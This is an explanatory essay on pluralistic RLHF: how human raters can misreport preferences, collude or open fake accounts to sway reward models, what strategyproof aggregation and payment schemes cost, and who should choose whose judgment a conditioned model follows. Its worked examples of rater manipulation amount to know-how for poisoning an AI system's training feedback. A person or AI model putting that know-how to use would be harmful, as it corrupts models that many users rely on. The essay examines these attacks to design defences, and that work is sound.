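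Their example for the averaging method has two raters and two responses. Suppose Ana values only warmth and Ben values only detail. Response A has 0.5 points of each quality, and response B has 0.75 points of warmth and no detail. Response A is worth 0.5 to each rater, for a total of 1. Response B is worth 0.75 to Ana and nothing to Ben, so A wins. If Ana claims to dislike detail as much as she likes warmth, response A appears worthless to her, its total falls to 0.5, and B wins. Ana gains 0.25 from the lie and Ben loses 0.5. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF.

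In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In a simplified version of the proof, nine raters each gain 1 from response A. A tenth gains nothing from A and 0.01 from B, but claims to gain 10 from a feature only B has. The method picks B, and the group's total benefit falls from 9 to 0.01. The damage is limited only by how strong a preference the method lets one person express.

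Adding honest raters doesn't always reduce the influence of one who misreports. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, consider a cautious rule that takes the lowest probability any rater gives to each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one rater wants a 60–40 split between two answers and everyone else wants 20–80, honest reports give 33–67. The first rater can get 60–40 by reporting roughly 87–13, however many other raters there are.

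These are worst cases, and one voter's lie seldom changes the result of an ordinary election. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) reviews proofs that, under several common voting rules and with random votes, the chance that one voter can change the result by lying approaches zero as the electorate grows. But each voter in those elections has only one ballot, while a method that adds up rewards can let one rater outweigh nine others.

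### What the remedies cost

Making a method fully strategyproof can reduce the total benefit to raters by more than the lying it prevents would. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method will in some cases deliver at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of raters. For example, suppose a method always follows one fixed rater out of ten, which leaves that rater no reason to lie. That rater's favorite response might be worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the other nine, when a different response would have been worth almost 1 to all ten.

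The proposed method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's weights on a set of features, and the uncertainty in each estimate, then takes the median weight for each feature. It then searches for the language model that does best under the least favorable medians consistent with the data. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n).

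The method needs a lot of data. Part of the bound on its error grows as k√(d/n), so if the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant, or eight times as many in total. The proof also assumes that a language model can adjust every feature independently, which is unlikely for text because adding detail usually adds length.

The median also ignores how strongly a minority feels. The researchers' bound assumes that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows, but this fails when preferences are lopsided. In the medicine example, if nurses prefer the dosing answer 99% of the time, the average reward gap favors that answer. The median gap is still the other raters' −0.85, so the median favors the referral no matter how many raters there are.

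Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that two simpler methods are strategyproof when each request offers two responses and each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. In one, raters vote on every request. The other, random dictatorship, picks a rater at random and follows that person's preference. Neither method takes account of how strongly raters prefer one response to the other. In the medicine example, voting always refers the user to a doctor, while random dictatorship gives the dosing range 42% of the time. Voting on each request is strategyproof partly because there are only two responses, but a chatbot has far more than two to choose from.

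Developers could keep the average and charge raters for the effect of their reports on everybody else, as Park and colleagues propose. In the earlier example, where the true ratings are 3, 6 and 6, each rater's dissatisfaction can be measured as the squared distance between their true rating and the result. Without the first rater, the result would be 6 and the other two would have no dissatisfaction. The first rater's honest report moves the average to 5, which raises the dissatisfaction of the other two by 1 each, so the first rater pays 2. Adding that rater's own dissatisfaction of 4 gives a total of 6. Reporting 0 would reduce the rater's dissatisfaction to 1 but raise the charge to 8, for a total of 9, so the rater does better by reporting honestly.

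The drawback is that honest dissent costs money. Under the same formula, the raters who report 6 pay only 0.5 each, a quarter of what the dissenter pays. This would give people with unusual views a reason not to take part, and a conditioned model needs their views most. The charges also work only if the formula measures dissatisfaction correctly. A campaigner who cares more than the formula allows for may still find lying worth the price. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that AI companies could deduct them from raters' pay.

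Other schemes pay raters according to how their answers relate to other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these as a way to elicit honest opinions when nobody can check which answer is right. The simplest versions pay for agreement, so they can penalize raters who honestly hold a minority view.

### Whether a small group is easier to capture

When raters are almost evenly divided, it takes fewer people to change the result in a small group than in a large one. If 10,000 people vote at random between two options, the margin is typically about √10,000, or 100 votes. For a group of 200, it is about 14. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz proved in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) that the coalition needed to manipulate an election also grows with the square root of the number of voters, for a broad class of voting rules and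 under certain assumptions about how votes vary. In simulations from *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), a coalition of about that size could elect a randomly chosen candidate roughly half the time.

Fourteen colluders would rarely affect a pool of 10,000 raters. If they all joined the same group of 200, they could often decide close questions when a selector relies on that group. But the damage would be limited to requests that condition on that group.

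A small group that agrees strongly can be as hard for infiltrators to outvote as a larger, more divided one. Suppose the medicine example had 10,000 raters, 2,000 of them nurses. The whole pool prefers the referral by 5,800 to 4,200, and the nurses prefer the dosing answer by 1,800 to 200. Both margins are 1,600, so overturning either result would take the same number of infiltrators.

A jury can also increase individual raters' influence. If moderators give non-binary jurors 31.5 times their share of the dataset, each non-binary rater has on average 31.5 times as much influence, and so does anyone who falsely claims to be non-binary.

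Removing raters who disagree with the consensus protects only partly against misreporting. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the algorithm that the social network X uses to decide which user-written fact-checks to publish. The algorithm selects notes that people with opposing views both find helpful, and it filters out raters who often disagree with the final decisions. The researchers ran the real algorithm on 10,750 simulated raters, some of whom marked down every note they thought was helpful. The filter caught most of them while they were few. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they shifted the decisions enough to escape it, and the algorithm stopped publishing any helpful notes.

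The exact threshold may not apply to reward models, and the algorithm withheld over 40% of helpful notes in realistic simulations even when every rater was honest. But inferring raters' expertise from agreement has the same weakness, and it takes fewer people to make up a given percentage of a smaller pool. Twelve percent of a 200-rater pool is 24 people, compared with 1,200 in a pool of 10,000.

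### Recruiting raters who might lie

Lying about identity is a familiar problem for citizens' assemblies, which fill their seats by lottery with quotas for different groups. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports anecdotes from practitioners that people who misreport their traits usually claim to belong to a marginalized group, often one with few volunteers, and tend to choose traits that are hard to check.

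Quotas make it worthwhile for volunteers to lie about which group they belong to. Suppose an assembly reserves two of its 12 seats for a group with four volunteers and fills the other ten from 400 people. One of the 400 has a 2.5% chance of a seat, but can raise it to 40% by falsely claiming to belong to the small group. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) reports that, under two established selection methods, colluders can raise their chances by almost 100 percentage points as the pool of volunteers grows. It proposes making the lottery as random as the quotas allow, and proves that under certain assumptions no method is harder to manipulate.

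Developers who recruit raters for a conditioned model face the same incentives, and strategyproof rules won't help if one person can pose as several. If the rater who scored the response 3 opens two more accounts and gives the same score from each, the ratings become 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median drops from 6 to 3.

Developers therefore need to confirm that each account belongs to a different person and, where possible, that the person has the trait that gives them influence. They can check a nursing license, but they have no comparable way to verify that someone is conservative or easily offended. For groups like these, it would be safer to recruit many more members than a jury needs, through several unconnected channels, and draw the jurors at random after the ratings are in.

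## Who sets the condition on each request

Even with a well-recruited pool of raters, someone or something must decide whose judgment applies when a particular user asks about a medicine. The developer that trains the model can fix one condition before release, and a business that builds a product on the model can fix one for its customers. Users can choose for themselves, or the system can infer a condition from the conversation. An outside body, such as a citizens' panel or a regulator, can require or forbid a condition for everyone. These five kinds of selector know different things about the person asking, and one that guesses badly enough does worse than a pooled model.

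### Choosing a condition and judging under it

A conditioned model can fail because the selector picks the wrong condition, or because the model misjudges what people under the right condition would prefer. In 2024, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, proved that the total error is never larger than the sum of these two errors. Write g(c) for the true reward gap between two responses under the correct condition c, and ĝ(c) for the model's estimate of it. If the selector picks condition s, then

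|g(c) − ĝ(s)| ≤ |g(c) − ĝ(c)| + |ĝ(c) − ĝ(s)|.

The term |g(c) − ĝ(c)| is the model's error under the correct condition, and |ĝ(c) − ĝ(s)| is how far the selector's choice moves the model's estimate.

Suppose a nurse asks about the medicine. The true gap is +2.20 in favor of D, the dosing answer, but the model estimates it as +1.50 for nurses and −0.85 for other people. With the nurse condition, the estimate is off by 0.70 but still favors D. If the selector picks "other rater" instead, the error grows by 2.35 to 3.05, and the nurse gets R, the referral to a doctor.

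A better selector can't help if the model's output doesn't depend on the condition. A model that always outputs the pooled gap of −0.32 will be off by 2.52 for every nurse, and all of that error comes from the model's judgment.

To measure judgment separately, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write requests, each with two responses and two conditions that favored opposite responses. For example, a student who wants an essay defending pineapple on pizza might need it for a nutrition class or for a business competition. Without the condition, models did no better than chance. When the condition was a sentence about what the response should contain, an existing reward model picked the right response 86.7% of the time, and further training on such examples raised this to 98.5%. When the condition described the user's situation, training raised accuracy from 74.9% to 96.2%.

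The same reward model sometimes ignored a condition completely. When the researchers instructed it to rate poor responses highly, its ratings still matched users' ordinary preferences 65% of the time on a sample of real chatbot comparisons. The additional training lowered this to 52%, but a model that followed the instruction would have scored far below 50%.

Pitis and colleagues then tested selection and judgment together. They invented five users, had GPT-4 Turbo label each one's preferences, and inferred a written profile of each user from a few of those labels. Their trained reward model predicted the remaining labels with this accuracy:

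| What the reward model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No profile | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

With 32 choices, imperfect selection lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Even with a perfect selector, the model would have been wrong about 20% of the time. The users were simulated, and GPT-4 Turbo both labeled their preferences and inferred their profiles, so real people would probably be harder to classify. Tests on real people's choices have found much smaller gains from personalization, or none.

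Accuracy was higher with narrow conditions than with broad ones: 98.5% with a specific criterion, 96.2% with a description of the situation and 80.3% with a general profile. But a narrow condition leaves more of the decision to whoever sets it. In the extreme case that Pitis and colleagues describe, the condition states which response is preferred, so whoever sets it chooses the answer and the reward model has nothing left to judge.

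### How accurate a selector has to be

The medicine example shows how good selection has to be before conditioning is worthwhile. Suppose that the reward model judges perfectly and that 20% of users are nurses, the same share as among the raters. Suppose also that the selector identifies a user's group correctly with probability a, whichever group it is. Call users satisfied if they get the response they prefer. A nurse is satisfied with probability 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), and another user with probability 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a). The average is

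0.2 × (0.1 + 0.8a) + 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.4a) = 0.26 + 0.48a.

A pooled model gives everyone R and satisfies 58% of users. A conditioned model satisfies a share of 0.26 + 0.48a, where a is the selector's accuracy, so it does better than the pooled model only when a exceeds two thirds. It satisfies 74% of users with a perfect selector and 64% with an 80% accurate one. With a selector that chooses at random, it satisfies 50%, which is worse than the pooled model.

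The formula requires the selector to be equally accurate for both groups. A selector that calls everyone "other" is right 80% of the time, yet it satisfies only 58%, because it gives everyone R just as the pooled model does. If a selector recognizes a share s of the nurses and mistakes a share f of the other users for nurses, it satisfies

0.58 + 0.16s − 0.32f.

Conditioning therefore helps only if the selector recognizes nurses at more than twice the rate at which it mistakes other people for them.

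A selector can avoid most of the risk by using its estimate of the probability that the user is a nurse. D is the better choice when that probability exceeds one third, and R is better otherwise. If its estimates are accurate, a selector that follows this rule does at least as well on average as the pooled model.

When the condition is uncertain, Pitis and colleagues instead average the rewards, weighting each condition by its probability. In the medicine example, this rule switches to D when the user has a 28% chance of being a nurse, rather than 33%, because it also counts how strongly nurses prefer D. The two rules therefore give different answers for a user with a 30% chance of being a nurse.

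### Developers, businesses and users

A developer that fixes the condition does so before any user sends a request. It knows its raters and perhaps how people generally use its products, but nothing about the person making a given request. If it has to pick one condition for everybody in the medicine example, following the other raters satisfies 58% of users and following the nurses satisfies 42%. Its mistakes also affect every product that other companies build on the model.

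Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personalisation within bounds* that ordinary training, in which the developer sets no condition, amounts to "implicit personalisation" toward the raters who happen to supply the data. They point to an OpenAI project in which five contractors provided half of the data, and an Anthropic project in which about 20 workers provided 80%.

A business sets the condition when it builds its product, and it may know its customers well. If a hospital runs an app whose users are 90% nurses, giving everyone D satisfies 84% of them and giving everyone R satisfies 16%. The hospital can choose D without identifying anyone, but 70% of the users who aren't nurses would rather have the referral. A business may also choose a condition to protect itself. For example, a hospital worried about lawsuits might pick R even if few of its staff want it. A company that runs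 a general chatbot knows little more about its users than the developer does.

Users know the most about who they are and why they are asking. If every user in the medicine example named their group truthfully, the system would satisfy 74% of them. But many people never change a setting. If half of the nurses selected "nurse" and nobody else did, it would satisfy 66%.

Users may also not know which group's judgment would serve them best. A patient can't easily tell whether the dosing answer nurses prefer is also a good one for patients. A choice made for one question may carry over to others, so someone who selects "nurse" for questions about medicines may later get nurses' opinions on tax law. Users can also lie about who they are to try to get restricted answers.

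### Automatic selection

A system that infers the condition can set it on every request without any extra step from the user. It has access to the request's text and often to earlier conversations. Shen and colleagues' router, for example, can also use a user's demographics or history.

Suppose 60% of nurses and 10% of other users write "mg/kg" when they ask about a dose, and the system treats everyone who does as a nurse. It then satisfies 64% of users, 6 percentage points more than the pooled model. About 12 of every 20 people it treats as nurses are nurses.

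If only 5% of another product's users are nurses, only 24% of the people who write "mg/kg" there are nurses. That is below the one-third threshold, so acting on this clue would lower satisfaction. A selector that worked well on the developer's test data can therefore fail when a business with different customers uses it.

The system also has to work out which traits matter to a question. Being a nurse may matter for a question about doses but not for one about capital punishment. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, gave that decision to a language model. These Amazon researchers wanted to predict how a country's population would answer a survey question without training on any survey answers. Their method has four steps:

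1. A language model picks the traits most relevant to the question from education, religion and ethnicity. The method always adds age and gender.
2. The method lists every combination of the chosen traits and estimates its share of the population from public statistics. A language model then removes combinations that it considers implausible.
3. For each remaining group, a language model describes a typical member and writes several different views that people in the group might hold.
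4. A language model predicts the survey answers that go with each view. The method averages these predictions within each group and then across groups.

The method estimates a group's size by multiplying the shares of people who have each of its traits. If 30% of a country's people have degrees and 20% are over 65, it estimates that 6% are over 65 with degrees, even if few older people there went to university.

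Wu and colleagues tested the method with four small open models on 2,088 questions covering 131 countries. They compared the predicted answers with the real ones using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions match and increases as they differ more. For one model, the distance fell to 0.268, from 0.355 under Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages the predictions of models trained on different communities' writing. Across all four models and a subset of questions about health and the environment, the reduction ranged from 8% to 26%.

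On the health and environment questions, replacing the model's choice of traits with a fixed list hurt results more than removing any other part of the method. On the full set of questions, writing only one view per group hurt results most. In a separate check against real respondents' answers, writing one view instead of several raised the distance for individual groups from 0.267 to 0.381. This fits the evidence from rating datasets that members of a demographic group often disagree with each other.

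The method predicted best when every group counted equally, regardless of size. Wu and colleagues found that the method's errors tended to be larger for bigger groups, which may explain why giving those groups less weight helped. They warn against treating equal weights as a general rule of fairness. In the medicine example, weighting nurses and other people equally would lead the system to predict that 60% prefer D. The true figure is 42%, so the system would recommend the wrong response for the population.

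The method predicts the opinions of a population, and Wu and colleagues say it isn't designed to infer any identifiable person's beliefs. A chatbot could use only the step that chooses relevant traits, but in the medicine example that step would miss occupation, the trait that matters, because it isn't on the list. It might pick education instead, which would group a history teacher with a nurse. The researchers also caution that the language model's choices may reproduce stereotypes, and that its plausibility filter can remove real minority groups.

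A chatbot would then need to know each user's traits. If users haven't mentioned them, it would have to guess from names, spelling or earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues list profiling and loss of privacy among the main risks of personalization, and the benefit can be small. Suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of women and men as users, and 59% of the women and 41% of the men prefer one response to another. Guessing each user's gender with 80% accuracy would raise the share of users who get the response they prefer from 50% to 55%, but the guess would be wrong for 20 users in every hundred.

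A hidden guess is also hard to correct. A nurse who receives only the referral can't tell whether the system classified her as a patient or gives everyone the same answer. If the system asked "Do you need this for your work?", she would know what the answer depends on and could decline to say. The system could also avoid guessing by giving both the referral and the dosing range, but not if the range were unsuitable for some users.

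### Citizens' panels and regulators

An outside body usually sets rules in advance for many products. It can take evidence from nurses, patients and pharmacists, and it doesn't have to protect a company's sales, but it doesn't see the individual request. In the medicine example, a regulator might let chatbots give dosing ranges only to licensed staff, or require a warning with every range. Such a rule can go out of date, fit some products badly, or impose the views of whoever controls the regulator.

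Citizens' panels have so far worked mainly on general principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. The participants did not decide whose judgment should apply to particular requests.

Some governments have made rules about models' values. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values", which in effect sets one standard for all users. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 limited federal agencies to buying language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It directs developers not to build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A user can still ask for a political group's view, but the order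 counts against a system that selects one secretly. The order covers federal purchases, so it doesn't bind models sold only to the public. Neither rule specifies which raters a developer must use.

### What companies' published rules let people change

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports how the company divides control. OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. (OpenAI calls these businesses "developers".)

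How much a business or user can change depends on the type of rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), from March, explains the main types:

| Type of rule | Examples | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Refusing to help build a bomb | Only a change by OpenAI |
| User-level default | Truthfulness and objectivity | An explicit instruction from a business or user |
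| Guideline | Tone and style | An explicit instruction, or hints in the context |

The distinction between an instruction and a hint matters for automatic selection because, under these rules, a model may infer a user's preferred tone from the conversation but shouldn't change its factual stance without an explicit request. One set of rules does depend on who the user is. OpenAI applies extra safeguards to users under 18, and neither the business nor the user can remove them.

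Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions before and after the October update and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, says that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules so that models would follow users' preferences more closely.

The update also added guidance on using memories and earlier conversations. According to Mowshowitz, models should adjust to what they know about a user without overgeneralizing, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. Where possible, they should use the information silently or naturally. This makes conversation smoother but wrong inferences harder to notice. Under another passage, however, a model may raise points that might change a user's mind, but may not treat its prediction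 of the user's decision as one already made. By the same reasoning, a model that suspects a user is a nurse shouldn't act as though the user had asked for a nurse's answer.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, divides control similarly. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, businesses can adjust Claude's behavior within them, and users can adjust it further where the business allows. Under the constitution, Claude should also be more cautious about requests to loosen a restriction than about requests to be more careful.

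None of these documents shows that a deployed reward model takes a rater's group as an input. They describe how a model should behave, and OpenAI calls its Spec "an interface, not an implementation". A developer could achieve the same behavior with a pooled reward model. If a user writes "answer as you would for a nurse", that instruction is part of the request x, which every reward model takes as input, so no separate condition z is necessary. Models may also not behave as the documents describe, since OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

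### Dividing control into tiers

Kirk and colleagues proposed in 2023 that several selectors should share control, with each bound by the limits above it. Their framework has three tiers:

| Tier | What it covers | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| One: immutable restrictions | Responses that are very likely illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence | The company that provides the model must apply them |
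| Two: optional restrictions and requirements | An organization's own rules, such as a house style or a duty to present several views | The company that provides the model or the one that provides the application |
| Three: tailored requirements | The responses a user wants | The user |

A lower tier can't override a higher one. A user might get a rude or sarcastic chatbot under Tier Three, but not help with a bomb if Tier One prohibits it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the system mostly refuse requests that break Tier One rules, but that it could answer some that conflict with Tier Two rules, adding a warning or an offer of support.

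Tiers One and Two set the same limits on responses whichever group or person is selected. A system using a conditioned reward model therefore can't rely on having approved the group and must also check the response. Nurses may be a suitable group for questions about doses, yet a model of their preferences could still score a harmful response highly.

In the medicine example, giving a general dosing range is legal in most places, so Tier One would not settle the question. Under Tier Two, a pharmacy's app could allow D and a children's homework app could rule it out. Only the pharmacy's customers would then have a choice under Tier Three.

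The framework still fits current practice fairly well. When Kirk and colleagues wrote it, they said that public chatbots such as ChatGPT did not yet offer personalization at scale. OpenAI now has rules for how its models use memories of a user, and its order of authority resembles the framework's three tiers, although its hard rules cover more than illegal content.

The problems Kirk and colleagues identified have also persisted. Their framework relies on the model's provider to enforce Tier One, but anyone with enough skill can retrain a model whose weights are public. A business could download one, train it on the preferences of any group it liked, and drop the restrictions. Companies have since released far more capable open models than those available in 2023.

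Personalization also makes a system harder to audit, because its behavior varies between users and changes as it learns from them. A reward model conditioned on five traits with four values each has 1,024 possible conditions, and testing one may reveal little about the others.

Kirk and colleagues also leave open which principles companies should use to set Tier Two limits on legal content. The company that writes those rules would therefore decide whether users have any choice on a question like the one about the medicine.

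## Which raters should count on which questions

A company that sets limits for a medicine chatbot has to decide whether those limits should reflect the judgment of its own staff, nurses, patients or the public. The choice depends on the role it wants raters to play, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three such roles.

When raters act as an extension of the designers, they try to judge as the designers would if they had time to read every response, and the designers can overrule them freely. When raters provide evidence, they tell the designers something the designers don't already know. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a joke offensive. When raters have authority, they settle a question on the public's behalf, and the designers have reason to follow the decision even when they think it is wrong.

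How much a rating counts as evidence depends on what the rater knows, but raters have authority because of who they are. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no authority. A group can have authority if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company has agreed to follow its decisions.

### What each role requires

The role affects every stage of collecting judgments:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
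|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own answers | A majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, is this true?" | See whether raters agree | A majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages |
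| Authority | A random or representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Don't expect agreement | Depends on what is fair |

For authority, Coyne starts from majority rule, partly because people who lose one vote can hope to win others. That reason is weaker for a group that nearly always loses, as nurses might on questions about doses if 80% of the voters are not nurses.

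A company can defeat its own purpose if it recruits raters for their expertise and then screens them for agreement with the designers. Suppose it recruits nurses for their knowledge of doses, but drops any applicant who matches the designers' answers on less than 75% of a screening test. Half of the test resembles the medicine example, where the designers prefer R, the referral. On the other half, everyone agrees with the designers. Nurses match the designers 10% of the time on the first half and always on the second, or 55% overall. Other applicants match them 85% of the time. The company would therefore reject the typical nurse for using the knowledge it recruited nurses for.

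According to Coyne, OpenAI used a 75% threshold of this kind in 2022 when it recruited raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", so the threshold suited their purpose. But they also asked applicants how well they could recognize sensitive speech about different groups, a skill that calls for hiring people who know things the designers don't.

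Extension and evidence can work together if the designers themselves aim to follow the facts or a community's views. They should then recruit people who judge those well, whether or not those people agree with them. Authority and extension can't be combined, because representatives whom the company removes for disagreeing with it no longer represent anyone else. Authority and evidence can often be combined. For example, people have reason to accept a trial jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were drawn at random.

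Vague instructions can also lead raters to apply different standards. OpenAI told its raters to make sure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own standards. A conditioned reward model can then treat the resulting differences as disagreements between groups. For example, nurses might prefer the dosing answer, D, based on what they know, while other raters prefer R based on a guess at the company's policy.

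### Splitting a response into separate questions

Since no single role suits every quality of a response, Coyne recommends that developers collect judgments on each quality separately. These are the suggested roles for four kinds of question:

| Question | Coyne's example | Suggested role | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about what customers like | No answer is correct, and the company has a claim over its own product |
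| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's views | The community's standards settle it |
| Political controversy | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | The winner is a matter of fact, but declining to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy |
| Factual accuracy | Is the model right about a medication dose? | Evidence about facts | There is a correct answer, and the designers know it no better than the raters |

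The election example is the hardest to accept. A representative panel could vote to keep a model silent about a well-established fact, and users who wanted the truth wouldn't get it from the model. Coyne says that raters' authority need not be unlimited, but doesn't say what the limits should be.

Coyne discusses how developers collect judgments for training, but the distinction can also be applied to how a deployed system picks a condition for a request, because that choice also requires a reason to follow one group's judgment over another's. In the medicine example, the choice between D and R combines at least three questions, and the reasons for following a group's judgment differ among them.

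The first question, what dose is safe, is one of fact, so the selector should rely on pharmacists, nurses and others who know the drug, whoever is asking. If most patients think a dangerous dose is safe, the selector shouldn't treat their majority as evidence that it is.

The user should mainly decide how blunt the answer is. This departs from Coyne, who leaves style to the company. But a company can pass that choice on, and OpenAI's published rules already let users change a model's tone. The user's authority also differs from a panel's because it covers only the user's own affairs and doesn't depend on representing anyone.

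Deciding who should get the figures means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the people who bear that risk have the best claim to decide. They include patients who might take too much, the families of people at risk of an overdose, and patients who can't easily reach a doctor and might guess at a dose if the chatbot refuses to help. Experts can estimate how many people each policy would harm, but they can't determine from pharmacology how much risk to accept in exchange for easier access.

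A single "nurse" condition would let nurses decide all three questions. Three separate reward models would avoid that, but someone would have to combine their scores. Suppose the models score D above R by 2 points on accuracy and 0.5 on tone, and R above D by 1.5 points on access. Adding the scores gives D a lead of 1 point. Doubling the weight on access gives R a lead of 0.5. Coyne accepts that weights like these again raise the question of whether designers, experts or representatives should set them.

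### The user's values and other people's risks

The user's claim is strongest when a refusal would force someone else's values on them. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, give the example of an AI assistant that won't buy meat because its rules forbid it. The assistant limits what the user can do, even though it doesn't order them to become a vegetarian, so the worry is that whoever set the rules is coercing the user.

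But as Steingrüber and Baum point out, the user isn't coerced if they can easily buy meat themselves or use another assistant. A supermarket that sells only vegan food doesn't coerce its customers as long as they can shop elsewhere. Similarly, a chatbot that withholds a dosing range doesn't coerce a user who can read it on the medicine's leaflet. A nurse whose hospital allows only one app has a stronger case for calling it coercion. Steingrüber and Baum therefore want safeguards against AI monopolies and against AI systems being aligned too uniformly. A company that offers several conditions gives its users some alternatives, though it can also withdraw them.

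Even without coercion, users have a claim to decide for themselves when they know best what is good for them. They often do, but *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes that a system can follow a user's instruction exactly and still damage the user's deeper interests. The paper treats preferences as evidence about how a system should behave, not as the final standard. Users therefore have a strong claim to decide the tone, since few others can judge it better and a mistake does little harm, but only a weak claim to decide the dose.

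Under the harm principle, people may do as they like unless they harm others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers using this principle to settle competing claims, and observes that someone still has to decide on the rules. The paper favors principles that come from fair public deliberation and that people actively endorse.

Giving third parties a say can also go too far, because almost any answer affects somebody. A neighbor who dislikes blunt language could claim a say in how a chatbot talks to everyone else. Political theorists face a similar problem in deciding who should belong to a democracy. One principle includes everyone a decision affects, which for a widely used chatbot could mean most of the world. Another includes only people the decision coerces, which could leave out the family of someone who takes an overdose. A sensible rule for chatbots might fall between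 the two, giving a say to people at serious risk of harm but not to people who merely disapprove.

Some people who face a serious risk can't act as raters. For example, a toddler who might swallow a parent's tablets can't rate responses about doses. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that other people may need to represent small children and animals, whose preferences are hard to find out. The toddler's representative would have to judge the child's interests, since the child has expressed no preference to report.

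### What the people at risk know

People who face a harm may also recognize it better than outsiders do. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position can give them knowledge that others lack. This argument rests on the evidence raters can provide rather than on their authority, so it supports asking a wide range of people, even if the sample doesn't match the population.

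In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of a group with ratings from outsiders. They took machine-written posts about eight groups, including Asian, Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people and women, and added invented conversations around some of the posts, for a total of 6,822 items. They aimed to have three group members and three outsiders rate how toxic each item would be to the group. Group members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often missed harm to Asian people, but they exaggerated harm to women and to Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. Overall, outsiders called more posts toxic than group members did.

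Not all of the 27.5% reflects special knowledge, because with only three raters on each side, chance would produce many disagreements. If all the raters came from a single population in which 74% would give the same answer on any given post, the majorities of two random panels of three would still differ about 28% of the time. But chance alone would make missed and exaggerated harm about equally common, and for several groups they weren't. The researchers also found statistically significant differences between the two sides' ratings.

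A difference in ratings doesn't show who is right, either. Suvarna and colleagues treat the group members' ratings as correct. That is reasonable if a post counts as toxic to a group when its members find it toxic, because the ratings are then meant to measure their opinions. It is less convincing if toxicity means a later effect, such as encouraging violence, which members might predict no better than anyone else.

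Comments in the image study by Rastogi and colleagues point to another risk of relying on outsiders. White women often justified their ratings by how an image might affect other people; one wrote that a picture "might be offensive to Argentinians". The researchers suggest that thinking about others' reactions may lead raters to overestimate harm. Only 8.4% of ratings came with a comment, and a language model summarized the comments, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

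### Groups that disagree within themselves

The people at risk may not agree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed as signs of solidarity. They asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge 100 posts containing a slur against their own group. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women.

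Only 21 people completed the task. The researchers recruited them through networks for people who work in AI, gave them no training, and don't claim that the figures apply more widely. Many posts contained few clues about who was speaking, so some of the disagreement may come from ambiguous posts rather than conflicting values. But better clues might not remove all of it, because raters in interviews traced their judgments partly to their own histories with the words.

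One response is to ask more about the post and less about the rater. Whether a slur was derogatory and whether the writer aimed it at themselves were more closely associated with the decision to report a post than most other features were. A reward model given this information in the request could distinguish cases that a condition such as "Black rater" would group together.

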